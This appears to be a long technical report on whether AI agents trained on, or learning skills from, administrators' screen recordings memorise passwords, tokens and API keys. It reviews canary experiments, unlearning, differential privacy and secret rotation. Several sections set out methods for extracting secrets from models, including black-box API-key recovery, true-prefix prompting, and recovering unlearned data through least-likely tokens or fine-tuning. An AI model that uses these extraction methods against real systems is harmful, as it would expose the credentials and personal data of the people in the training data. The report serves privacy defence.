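The experiment closest to an administrator's demonstration comes from OpenAI. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, October 2026) reports fine-tuning four open models that accept both images and text and have between 4 and 32 billion weights.

Each model trained for one pass over 10,000 desktop examples. In an ordinary example, the model receives a screenshot and a description of a button or field, and has to locate it. In a canary example, the model receives a Windows screenshot and an instruction to type the visible reference code into a search field. The target is an action such as `type("PRJ-TQW7-2KMP")`. OpenCUA's software stores an administrator's typing in almost the same form.

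The team made two versions of every canary example, one with the code visible in the screenshot and one with it masked. The instruction and the target were the same in both. Canary examples replaced ordinary ones, so the total remained 10,000. After training, the team masked the code in both conditions and ranked it against 19,999 decoys.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model the paper covers in most detail, masking the code during training raised median exposure to its maximum of 14.29 after only four appearances. With the code visible, median exposure was 1.39 after 128 appearances, close to the 1.10 of a model that had never seen the codes. At 128 appearances, canaries made up 46% of the training examples.

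The model had learned to copy the code from the screen. When the researchers displayed a different code, it typed the new code 91.2% of the time and never typed the old one.

The loss formula for fine-tuning suggests that a model is more likely to memorise a code that is masked on the screen. The format allows 2⁴³ codes, so a model that has to guess starts with a loss of at least about 43 bits. If the code is visible, the model can copy it, which brings the loss close to zero and leaves training almost nothing to correct. If the code is masked, the model can reduce the loss only by storing in its weights a link between the code and the rest of the example.

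All four models showed the same contrast. With the code masked, median exposure reached the ceiling after four appearances in two models, eight in another and 16 in the largest.

Models took longer to recover the exact code. The table gives the share of tests in which a model typed the whole code correctly while the code was masked. Each percentage comes from 216 tests, covering 72 codes with three training runs each.

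| Appearances in training | Code masked in training: lowest to highest of the four models | Code visible in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% to 63.9% | 0% |
| 16 | 33.8% to 99.1% | 0% |
| 32 | 96.3% to 100% | 0% |
| 64 | 99.5% to 100% | 0% |
| 128 | 100% | 0% |

After the true code had appeared 16 times, the largest model ranked it first in 199 of the 216 tests but typed it correctly in only 73.

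One reason for the gap is that the list of candidates is only a sample. The format allows about 8.8 trillion codes, so even if 400 million of them were more probable than the true one, the true code would still have roughly a 40% chance of beating all 19,999 random decoys. An exposure of 14.29 therefore shows that the model has learned something about the code, but not that an attacker could get it in a few guesses. The exact-recovery figures are better evidence of practical danger, and they become alarming somewhere between eight and 32 appearances.

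A developer would be unlikely to notice the memorisation from the model's performance. On OSWorld-G, a test of finding items on a screen, fine-tuning without canaries raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 37.45% to 48.56%. Adding masked canaries, even at 128 appearances each, reduced accuracy by no more than 2.61 percentage points on average for any of the four models.

The result also held for text. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, to classify customers' banking questions, and added four-digit reference numbers to some of them. With 10,000 possible numbers, the maximum exposure was 13.29. Median exposure reached this maximum by 16 appearances when the input hid the number, but was still below 1.2 after 64 when the input contained it. In a task about financial tables, another model was trained on each visible number 512 times and had a median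 exposure of 0.87.

### Codes that are visible but hard to read

A secret can be on the screen in a form that the model cannot easily use. To test this case, Schwarzschild and colleagues displayed each of the code's eight random characters as eight binary digits, while still training the model to type the normal code. The screen contained all the necessary information, but the model could not produce the code by copying alone.

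Exposure was between the two extremes. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, median exposure was 6.58 after four appearances and 12.70 after 16. But when the binary display was hidden, the four models almost never typed an exact code, even after 128 appearances.

The models also did not learn to convert binary. After 128 appearances, they could type nearly all the trained codes when they saw the binary versions, but they got none of the new codes right. They had apparently learned which code went with which familiar pattern.

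Harder conversions tended to produce more memorisation. In another test with four appearances, reversing the order of the characters barely raised exposure, and moving each letter and digit four places along raised it to 3.05. Doing both, with all eight characters reversed, raised it to 8.76.

Administrators also handle encoded secrets. Kubernetes, for example, displays secrets in base64. If an administrator decodes one outside the recorded window and types the result, a model that can read base64 may learn to copy the secret from the encoded text, while a model that can't is more likely to memorise it.

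Small or blurred text can have a similar effect. In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer questions about scanned documents. The answers were in the images during training, so the models could in principle have read them every time. The researchers then blanked out the answers and compared each model with one trained without those examples, to exclude answers that a model could work out from the rest of the page.

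A model called Donut reproduced 63 of 4,654 answers that it had apparently memorised. When Pinto and colleagues trained it on images at the lowest resolution, the number rose to 756. Some of the memorised answers were personal details that occurred only once in the training data. The researchers suggest that a model relies on memory when the image is hard to read.

This limits the reassuring part of the OpenAI result, because a visible secret is safer only if the model can read it. Developers often shrink screenshots to save computing power, so a token in small terminal text may be clear to the administrator but unreadable in the version the model receives. However, Donut is an old and weak reader by current standards, and PaLI-3, a stronger model in the same study, memorised much less.

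### Repetition, timing and other secrets

A model generally memorises a secret better the more often it appears in training, but the same number of appearances can have very different effects depending on when they occur. One reason is the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of examples changes the weights. Some developers keep it constant, while others start high and reduce it almost to zero by the end, for example along a cosine curve.

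Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the two schedules for GPT-OSS-20B. Each hidden number appeared eight times, all within the first, middle or last fifth of training. The table shows median exposure at the end of training.

| Learning rate | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Cosine decay | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

When the learning rate was constant, less training remained to overwrite a secret that appeared late, but when the rate fell during training, the weights were hardly changing by the time such a secret appeared. In every training run, the four screen-reading models also memorised late codes more under the constant schedule and less under the falling one. The schedules differed in how much learning they allowed overall, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

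Advice on when to place sensitive data in one kind of training can therefore be wrong for another. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted text at different stages of pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. The final models had not memorised text seen only in the first quarter, but they memorised text from the last quarter more strongly than text spread throughout. Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early, but under the falling schedule in the OpenAI experiments, early placement would have produced the most memorisation.

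The spacing between a code's appearances in training also affects how strongly a model memorises it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained with the falling rate, memorised a code more strongly when its two appearances were 125 weight updates apart than when they were 16 apart. A developer who shuffles a month of recordings before training will tend to spread out the administrator's logins.

Other canaries in the training data can change how strongly a model memorises a secret. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on masked codes that appeared only once or twice, then repeated the test with 28 additional codes that appeared eight or 16 times each. Median exposure of the original codes rose from 4.11 to 6.99 for those that appeared once, and from 9.97 to the ceiling for those that appeared twice. The extra canaries replaced 336 ordinary examples, so the loss of those examples may have contributed. Exact recovery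 did not improve for either group, and in the largest model, exposure of codes that appeared once fell slightly.

A second comparison, on an email-rewriting task, used the same examples in a different order. The team moved 64 repeated canaries from shortly after another group of canaries to shortly before it. Exposure rose for 86% of the canaries in that other group, with a median increase of 4.77. Familiarity with the format alone does not seem to explain the rise. In a single training run where the team replaced the 64 repeated canaries with 512 different ones that appeared once each, exposure was no higher than with no extra canaries.

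If real secrets behave the same way, a password that an administrator types every morning could make a rarely used one easier for the model to memorise. A company then couldn't judge the risk to a secret only by counting how often it appears.

### Where the payroll secrets fit

Whether a model memorises a typed secret depends mainly on whether it can read the secret in the input before having to produce it. It also matters whether the secret is in the target, so there are four cases.

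| | In the target (typed) | Not in the target (never typed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable on screen beforehand** | The model can copy it, so it has little reason to memorise it | Training does not directly reward the model for producing it |
| **Not readable on screen** | The model has to recall it: the worst case | The model has no opportunity to learn it from this recording |

A password field that shows dots, combined with a keystroke log, is an example of the worst case. The dots that hide the password from onlookers also prevent the model from copying it from the screen, while the log makes the password a training target. The service-account password would have been another example if the payroll administrator had typed it into such a field.

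The operator pasted the password, so where it appears in the training data depends on the recording software. If the software saves only the paste shortcut, the password is in neither the input nor the target. If it replaces the shortcut with the clipboard contents to make the demonstration easier to replay, the password becomes part of the target, which is the worst case.

Although the terminal displayed the database token as she typed it, the model has to produce the token from memory unless it was already readable somewhere, for example in an open settings file. This is because OpenCUA's software pairs her typing with the screen from just before she started, which shows an empty prompt. If she repeats the command while the first attempt is still on the screen, the model can copy the token the second time.

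The access key that the *SlotGuard* audit found in the list of running programs was on the screen, but nobody typed it during the session. That makes it less risky than the typed token, but it could still leak, because Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that models leaked personal data that had been only in the inputs.

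OpenCUA's written descriptions of the screen can copy such a key into the training target. The model can still see the key in the screenshot while it learns to write the description, so the OpenAI results suggest that it would mostly learn to transcribe the key rather than memorise it. The danger increases if someone masks the key in the screenshot but leaves it in the description, because the model can then no longer copy it from the screen.

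If a company's canaries (planted test codes) are readable on the screen, excellent results may falsely reassure it, because they don't show whether the model memorises secrets typed into password fields. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing a model with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with a different secret in its place, and varying when the canaries appear.

### From planted codes to real passwords

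Placing the payroll secrets in these cases is an inference. Schwarzschild and colleagues used made-up codes in selected tasks, and they warn against treating their figures as estimates of the risk to real private data. Real recordings differ in several ways, not all of which make memorisation less likely.

People often choose predictable passwords, so a model may rank `Summer2026!` above thousands of random strings without having seen it in training. *TRAP* (2026) points out that most memorisation scores compare the probability of a sensitive token with a reference, and that the choice of reference determines what counts as memorised. A fair test for a human-chosen password would need decoys that people might also have chosen.

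Real screens also change from day to day, whereas each canary always came with the same screenshot. This variation might make a real password harder to learn, but it is not a dependable protection. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of invented biographies instead of exact copies. When the biographies appeared often, the larger of the models trained on reworded versions was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies.

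A bigger uncertainty is whether memorisation depends on how many times a password appears or on its share of the training set. Four appearances among 10,000 examples is 0.04%. AgentNet, the OpenCUA dataset, has about 420,000 steps, so a password would need to appear about 170 times to have the same share. A large dataset gives considerable protection if the share matters, but four logins could be enough if the number of appearances matters. The screen-reading experiment cannot show which matters, because its training set was always the same size.

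Evidence from other settings suggests that dilution reduces memorisation but does not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's email-completion system. Even with 10,000 copies of a canary among a billion sequences, exposure reached only about 10, and the team's extraction methods could not recover it. Wei and colleagues found weaker memorisation when they planted the same text in 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. But with 16 copies of a biography in the 100 billion tokens, an attacker who knew most of its contents could infer a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy. Those 16 short copies made up far less than 0.04% of the tokens.

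An administrator's password can also soon appear many times in the recordings. Someone who logs in to the scheduler once a day enters it 40 times in 40 working days, and colleagues who share the account add more examples. If the developer makes three training passes over the recordings, the model processes each login three times.

Larger models will probably memorise secrets after fewer appearances. Wei and colleagues found this when they compared models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights trained on the same text. In the OpenAI experiment, the largest model needed the most appearances to reach the ceiling, but the team trained it with a peak learning rate one-fortieth of the others', so this result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

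Larger models may be somewhat less prone to memorising a secret that is visible but hard to read. After 128 appearances in binary, median exposure in the largest model was only 2.71, whereas with the code masked it had reached the ceiling after 16. Schwarzschild and colleagues conjecture that more capable models rely more on the encoded text and less on its surroundings. A more capable agent might therefore be safer with a secret it can decode but riskier with one masked by dots.

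### What reinforcement learning changes

Many developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a good score. This training can normally reward a recorded password only if the model produces it during an attempt.

This should make reinforcement learning less likely to implant new secrets, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found a low risk that a model would memorise the prompts used at this stage. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, argue that reinforcement learning mainly changes the style of a model's responses, so planted strings are a poor way to detect which documents a developer used. They instead planted stylistic habits, such as a pattern of punctuation after a rare marker in a document. Their method detected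 67% of the models trained on the documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this, because it reports recovering training data from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But it counted passages as recovered if they had nearly the same meaning as the training data. In the fine-tuned model where it also measured textual similarity, it found few close matches. A maths problem with slightly different numbers may still be useful to a competitor, but a password has to be exact to work.

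Reinforcement learning is more worrying for secrets that a model has already memorised. The code-completion study found that these secrets can persist through it, and Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, found that it can even make them easier to extract. They tested three models on 200 real email addresses from the public Enron email collection, excluding addresses that followed an obvious pattern. They then trained the models on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses.

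DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models, reproduced 31 of the 200 addresses before this training and 74 after it. The models never produced any of 100 invented addresses, so they were recalling real ones and not just guessing more freely. The researchers reported each model's results from its best point during training, which probably exaggerates the effect a little. The models had learned these addresses in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show that the same would happen with a password learned in fine-tuning.

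A company that tests a model for memorised passwords after imitation learning, and then trains it further with reinforcement learning, should repeat the test on the version it plans to release.

### Training on whole session logs

When a developer trains on a whole session log, the loss covers the computer's output as well as what the operator typed, so the model can also memorise secrets that nobody typed.

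*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that restricting the loss to the model's responses reduced near-verbatim extraction of the instructions in every combination of model and dataset tested. The experiment used written instructions rather than terminal output, but the mechanism should be the same.

A model predicting a log can use everything earlier in it, so it has to recall a token only the first time it appears and can copy it after that. This is another inference from the OpenAI results, but it suggests that a raw count of appearances can greatly overstate the risk. The GitHub token that Mayoral-Vilches found 1,023 times in three sessions might give a model only three occasions to recall it.

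However, long logs usually have to be cut into pieces that fit the model's input. If the token's previous appearance is in a different piece, the model cannot copy it and has to recall it instead. If three sessions were cut into a total of 100 pieces, each containing the token, the model would have 100 occasions to recall it instead of three.

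## Can secrets be extracted from a trained model, and can they be removed?

A model that has memorised a password will not necessarily reveal it. An attacker normally needs a way to query the model, some idea of what surrounded the password in the training data, and a way to check whether an answer is right.

If a company trains an agent on recordings of its administrators and gives it to all staff, every employee can query the model, and so can anyone who takes over an employee's account. If the company sells the agent, its customers can query it too.

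The surrounding material matters for extraction because a model memorises a secret as a continuation of that material. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether models could type a planted code by giving them the original screenshot with only the code masked. A colleague of the administrator may be able to open the login page of a company's payroll scheduler, which a stranger would struggle to recreate.

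An attacker who lacks this material can still extract training data, but has little control over what comes out. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) used inputs designed to make a model very uncertain about its next token, which tends to happen just before it recites memorised text. On up to 22.2% of prompts, Llama 2 70B, an older open model, reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of public training data. One example of such a leak in the paper is the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd". The attack required a copy of the model's weights.

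The last requirement, checking the answer, is often the hardest to meet. Language models readily generate fake keys and passwords that look real, so an attacker has to test each candidate on the real system or find other evidence that it is genuine.

### Recovering API keys from a model's answers

In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test of an outsider's chances of extracting secrets. They obtained 100 valid API keys from each of five services, put each key in a different snippet of code, and fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on the snippets. The loss covered the whole snippet, including the key. The attacker saw only the text of the models' answers, but knew roughly what the code around each key looked like because the services publish standard code for connecting to them.

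Asking each model to complete such code recovered, on average, between 28 and 44 of every 100 keys. The researchers then used plausible answers to train a second model on their own computer, where they could search it more thoroughly. This raised the averages to between 35 and 49, a gain of only five to seven keys per 100, so anyone who gave the original models the right prompt could get most of the keys that leaked.

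The full attack recovered 56 to 65 of the 100 Google keys, depending on the model, but only 6 to 17 of the OpenAI keys. Most of the candidates it produced were false. When the attacker's code was close to the original, about 24% of the plausible Google candidates and 2.4% of the plausible OpenAI candidates were real, so an attacker would have to try about four Google candidates or about 40 OpenAI candidates for each real key.

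These conditions favoured the attacker. With only 100 snippets for each service, a key made up a far larger share of the training data than a password would in a company's recordings. The model was also trained to produce text that included the keys, as it would be if a developer trained it on whole session logs.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were already in public use. They show six recovered keys, at least one from each model. For ethical reasons they did not try to use the keys, but they found all six on GitHub, so the models had evidently reproduced real strings rather than invented them. But the keys were already public, possibly in many copies, and may no longer have worked. This is much weaker evidence that a stranger could extract a password that appeared only in one company's recordings.

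### Personal data that appeared only in the input

A recording also contains secrets that the administrator saw but never typed. The closest evidence on these comes from medical and financial documents. In Szep and colleagues' *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, people's names appeared in the documents that a model read, but not in the answers it learned to give. The study used three datasets:

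- about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, which the model learned to classify;
- 2,553 German pathology reports, from which it learned to extract facts about tumours;
- 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, from which it learned to write plans for follow-up care.

The main measure was a true-prefix test, in which the researchers gave the model the 50 tokens immediately before a name in a training document and checked whether it continued with that name. An easier version also supplied the name's first letter. The test represents an attacker who has an anonymised copy of the records, much as someone might have a redacted copy of an administrator's session log.

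The table shows how many names each of seven models completed correctly in the easier test on the discharge summaries. The number of different names is in brackets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
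| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

The "before" column is a necessary baseline because the untuned models completed some names correctly without having trained on these private hospital records. They could presumably do this because many names are common or easy to guess from the text. Fine-tuning raised the total in four models and lowered it in three. Without the first letter, the totals after fine-tuning ranged from 1 to 40, and only two of the seven models improved.

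The most striking increase, from 25 to 91 completed names, was unusual. When Szep and colleagues trained the same model four more times with different random seeds, it completed between 29 and 36 names. None of the five runs produced more different names than the untuned model, which produced 15.

A looser count included any name from the dataset, whether or not it belonged in that document. By this count, fine-tuning raised the total for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,781 to 5,469, but the number of different names fell from 1,002 to 310. Telling the smallest Llama model that it was doing data recovery pushed the looser count above 46,000, but the untuned version reached almost the same figure.

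The study therefore shows that people can extract some names from a fine-tuned model, but not how many of those names the model memorised during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made a model much more confident about the real names in the discharge summaries. This is stronger evidence of memorisation, although some of the increase may come from learning the style of the records.

How often a name appeared in the training data was a weak predictor of how often the researchers could extract it. In one model, it explained less than 24% of the variation (R² = 0.237). Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the learning rate was ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more. In the canary experiments, by contrast, repetition had a strong effect, but those codes were in the target.

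The study was about names in text rather than passwords on screens. The financial dataset included synthetic passwords and API keys, but the results have no separate figures for them. A random password would in some ways make a cleaner test. An untuned model has almost no chance of guessing one, so a correct answer would be good evidence of memorisation.

### Differential privacy

Szep and colleagues also compared several ways to reduce leakage. One, differential privacy, limits how much any single training example can affect the finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset.

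At each training step, the software caps the influence of every example and then adds random noise to the combined change in the weights. This gives a mathematical guarantee. For any outcome, such as a model producing a particular password:

P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the example) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget. A smaller budget means stronger protection but usually requires more noise, which makes the model worse at its task. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

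Suppose a password is random, so that a model trained without it would almost never produce it. The first term is then close to zero, and δ sets the limit. With the researchers' δ of 0.00001, the chance of extracting a password that appears in one training example is at most about 0.001%. But the guarantee weakens quickly when the same password appears in several examples. With ε = 6, one of the budgets they tested, the limits are:

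- one example: 0.00001 = 0.001%
- two examples: 0.00001 × (1 + e⁶) ≈ 0.4%
- three examples: 0.00001 × (1 + e⁶ + e¹²) ≈ 163%

A limit above 100% guarantees nothing, though the real risk may be far lower because the noise still makes memorisation harder. The lack of a guarantee is a serious weakness for passwords, because administrators type the same ones again and again. A company could treat all of one person's recordings as a single example, but that takes more noise and still doesn't fully cover a password that several administrators share.

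Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, present Google's model of that name as the most capable trained from scratch with differential privacy, but acknowledge that the noise makes training less stable. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page gives a budget of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of training text. By the same calculation, this guarantee would lapse for a random password that appeared in 13 sequences, a number that an administrator who typed it every working day would reach in less than three weeks.

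Google's technical report found no detectable memorisation in VaultGemma. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test matched the guarantee for single records but probably missed the sequences a model is most likely to memorise, which are typically those that occur many times.

The 1-billion-weight model is also weak. Google reports a score of 26.45% on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25%, though the questions are difficult for any model this small.

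### How the remedies compared

The other three remedies in the study act more directly on the sensitive text:

- Unlearning takes a trained model and trains it further to make chosen items less likely. The version tested, UnDial, uses the model's own predictions as the target, after lowering the scores of the sensitive tokens.
- Regularisation applies the same pressure during fine-tuning, alternating it with ordinary training.
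- Preference training shows the model pairs of passages and rewards it for preferring the one in which a mask replaces the name.

The table gives results from two of the experiments. The financial columns give results for a model with 1 billion weights on the true-prefix test without the first letter. The discharge columns are for a model with 8 billion weights on the easier test. Plan quality measures how closely the follow-up plans matched the doctors' own.

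| Training | Financial: accuracy | Financial: names extracted | Discharge: plan quality | Discharge: names extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.1% | 3,402 | 0.399 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2% | 3,601 | 0.739 | 48 |
| Differential privacy (ε = 6) | 74.8% | 3,563 | 0.715 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 76.2% | 2,717 | 0.635 | 51 |
| Regularisation | 81.1% | 3,297 | not tested | not tested |
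| Preference training | 79.2% | 2,616 | 0.701 | 3 |

Differential privacy reduced accuracy on the financial task by 12 percentage points and barely reduced the number of names. It did better with the smallest Llama model on the discharge summaries, where, over several training runs, it cut the looser count from an average of 1,562 names to 327 while plan quality fell only from 0.719 to 0.701. But it was hard to tune, and on the pathology reports it reduced the task score from 0.862 to 0.551.

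Regularisation could make leakage worse. On the discharge summaries, it raised the smallest Llama model's correct completions in the easier test from 91 to 6,841, which covered 142 different names.

The researchers tested unlearning on names other than the ones they had told the model to unlearn. This task was harder than it might be in practice, because a company that knows which password has leaked could target that exact string.

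Preference training gave the best result in the table, reducing completions from 48 to 3 with a modest loss of quality. However, it teaches a model to write a mask where it would have written a name. The name may still be in the weights, and the true-prefix test can't determine whether it is.

### Can someone recover an unlearned secret?

Retraining a model without a secret takes a lot of compute, so a method that removes the secret with little compute would be valuable. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that such a method exists. Its tool, CodeEraser, targets sensitive strings in models that write code. It trains the model in reverse on the secret, making the model less likely to reproduce it, while preserving the model's knowledge of the surrounding code. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeEraser reduced memorisation of the targeted examples by 93.89% and kept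 99% of the model's performance, taking about 47 seconds per example.

Those results measure what the model would normally write. Someone who holds the weights can look beyond that output, as Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and fine-tuned models until the models had memorised every detail. They then applied five unlearning methods and tried to recover the deleted details.

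One unlearning method trains the model in reverse on the details to be deleted while trying to preserve its other behaviour. When asked for a deleted postcode, the resulting model wrote nonsense. But the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by considering only letters and digits and picking the *least* likely character at each position. This worked because the unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking.

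The 97% comes from a small test in which the researchers deleted only five people's postcodes. But the same procedure recovered nothing extra from a model that had never seen those postcodes. Methods that taught the model to refuse were also weak. After one of them, the model appeared to have lost 82% of the information about years of birth, but restricting its answers to possible years reduced the apparent loss to 3%. A method called negative preference optimisation worked better, though it still left traces.

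An attacker without the full probabilities can try fine-tuning, which some companies offer as a service. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on a model that had memorised private details from the Enron emails. The table shows the share of these details that three of the unlearned models revealed, first when asked directly and then after fine-tuning on 50 examples. The last column is a score for answering questions about news articles.

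| Model | Asked directly | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the emails | 14.5% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Unlearned by reverse training | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| Unlearned by preference training | 0% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| Unlearned by altering internal representations (RMU) | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

Reverse training looked almost perfect until someone fine-tuned the model. RMU brought the model close to one that had never seen the emails, but the model lost most of its ability to answer the news questions. The last row is above zero after fine-tuning, probably because many email addresses follow a pattern that a model can learn. Random passwords have no such pattern, so a similar test with them should have a baseline near zero.

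Unlearning may also help a company that doesn't know every secret in its data. Chen and colleagues gave the unlearning methods only 20% of the private details in this test, and the other 80% became about as hard to extract by direct questions as the 20% did. But they also came back just as easily after fine-tuning.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88% of unlearned knowledge returned. In this kind of test, researchers unlearn a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them, and ask about the rest, so the retraining data doesn't include the answers being tested. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that harmless training data can also bring back unlearned content, so a company could undo its own unlearning with a routine update.

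Retraining without the secret avoids these problems but creates another if the old model is still available. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that compares the old and new models for clues about what was removed. A company that retrains a model should therefore withdraw the old version.

Unlearning is still worth using as a stopgap. It can stop a model from revealing a password to an ordinary user while the company changes that password, but it is not good evidence that the password is no longer in the model.

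### Changing the secret

Changing a password is more reliable than any of these remedies because the old password stops working even if the model still contains it. GitHub gives the same advice about secrets in code, saying that deleting the file is not enough and the owner must revoke and replace the secret.

To replace a password that a model has memorised, the company creates a new one, switches every program to it, disables the old one, and checks that the old one no longer works. The new password should be random, because an attacker who extracts `Summer2026!` from the model will soon try `Summer2027!`. The company should also stop recording while the administrator makes the change, or the next model may learn the new password too.

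Many organisations don't change exposed secrets, even when anyone can see them. The security company GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for secrets and tests whether they work. Of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) attributes this to the fear that changing a secret will break something that depends on it.

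GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The figure also covers only secrets that software can check automatically, which by the company's own count excludes 46% of critical secrets. Some of the surviving keys may belong to abandoned hobby projects, whose owners have little reason to revoke them. An administrator's password might change sooner, particularly if the employer knows it leaked. Even so, the data contradict the assumption that a secret will probably have expired by the time someone extracts it from a model.

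An access route such as `jump02` stays open after every password has changed, and making a model unlearn the route would probably be harder than making it unlearn a password. Hu and colleagues point out that a private number has one correct form and is largely independent of other facts, whereas general knowledge can take many forms and overlaps with related knowledge. A model might describe the route by the server's name, its address, or a sequence of commands, and suppressing one description may leave the others.

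### Is extraction a realistic threat?

Extraction may be rare, and attackers may have easier options. The highest recovery rates come from experiments with small training sets, where the researchers knew what to look for. Outside the laboratory, attackers have to tell real secrets from plausible ones the model has made up, and many company systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords.

If an account locks after five attempts, and 2.4% of an attacker's candidates are real, as with the OpenAI keys, the chance of success is:

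1 − (1 − 0.024)⁵ ≈ 11%

With the 24% rate for Google keys, it would be about 75%. These rates come from experiments that favoured the attacker, so the chance against a real company would normally be lower. A database that accepts connections only from inside the company's network is harder still to attack, because an outsider can't test any guesses. Anyone who can open the recordings doesn't need to extract secrets from the model.

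A low success rate can be enough for an attacker, because one working administrator password may be all they need. Suppose a model has memorised 100 secrets and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of extracting each one. The chance of extracting at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacker can also keep trying for as long as the secrets stay valid, and the company may not recognise the attempts, because they can look like ordinary questions put to an agent.

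How much weight each side deserves depends on the secret and the attacker. An outsider has little chance of extracting the payroll service account's password, and less of using it. An employee with an ordinary account has a much better chance, because they can query the internal agent, open the same login page and test the answer from inside the network. If the company restricted or deleted the recordings after training, the model may be the only place that employee can get the password.

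Even a stranger can do damage with a cloud key, because many work from anywhere on the internet without a second proof of identity, and an attacker can check whether one works with a single request. If a company can't change every secret in its recordings before it releases a model, it should change the cloud keys first.

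## What do agents keep in saved skills and memory?

An agent may have written an administrator's password to a file, so an attacker may not need to extract it from a trained model. In "Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!", Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue that researchers have concentrated on memorisation and neglected more immediate leaks. They classified 1,322 privacy papers published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% concerned either memorised training data or cryptographic protection for conversations with a model. Less than 8% dealt with the other leaks they list: an agent passing on material from its input, a model inferring private facts from harmless ones, and a research agent collecting scattered public details about one person.

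The number of papers on a topic reflects how much researchers study it, not how much harm it does. The argument is still plausible for observing agents, because neither the exposure at Meta nor the screenshots that agents published on GitHub depended on training. A stricter test is to follow the payroll repair through a product that learns from a recording without training a model.

### From a recording to a saved skill

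In July 2026 Anthropic added a feature to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, that lets it learn skills from screen recordings and spoken explanations. The agent can run a saved skill when the same task comes up again, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork learns new skills through screen recordings and voice-over explanations*.

Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes how to record a task for Claude on a Mac. The user lets Claude record the screen and track the mouse and keyboard, then does the task, ideally explaining it aloud. The software captures video, clicks, typing and voice. Recording ends when the user clicks "Done" or after about 10 minutes. If time runs out, the software sends Claude everything it has captured, so a user who wants to discard the recording has to do so before then.

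Claude reviews the recording and proposes either a new skill or a change to an existing skill for the same task. The user can expand the proposal to read it before saving or dismissing it.

A skill is a folder containing a text file with a name, a description of up to 200 characters, and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Claude normally sees only the name and description, and reads the instructions when a request seems to match. A token in the instructions therefore enters the agent's input only when the agent uses the skill.

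Suppose the payroll administrator records her repair this way. The skill has to include the order of the steps and the server to connect through. It does not have to include the database token, only where to find it. Claude could write the login test in either of these ways:

- "Test the database login, using the payroll token from the password manager."
- "Test the database login with this command", followed by the command exactly as she typed it, token included.

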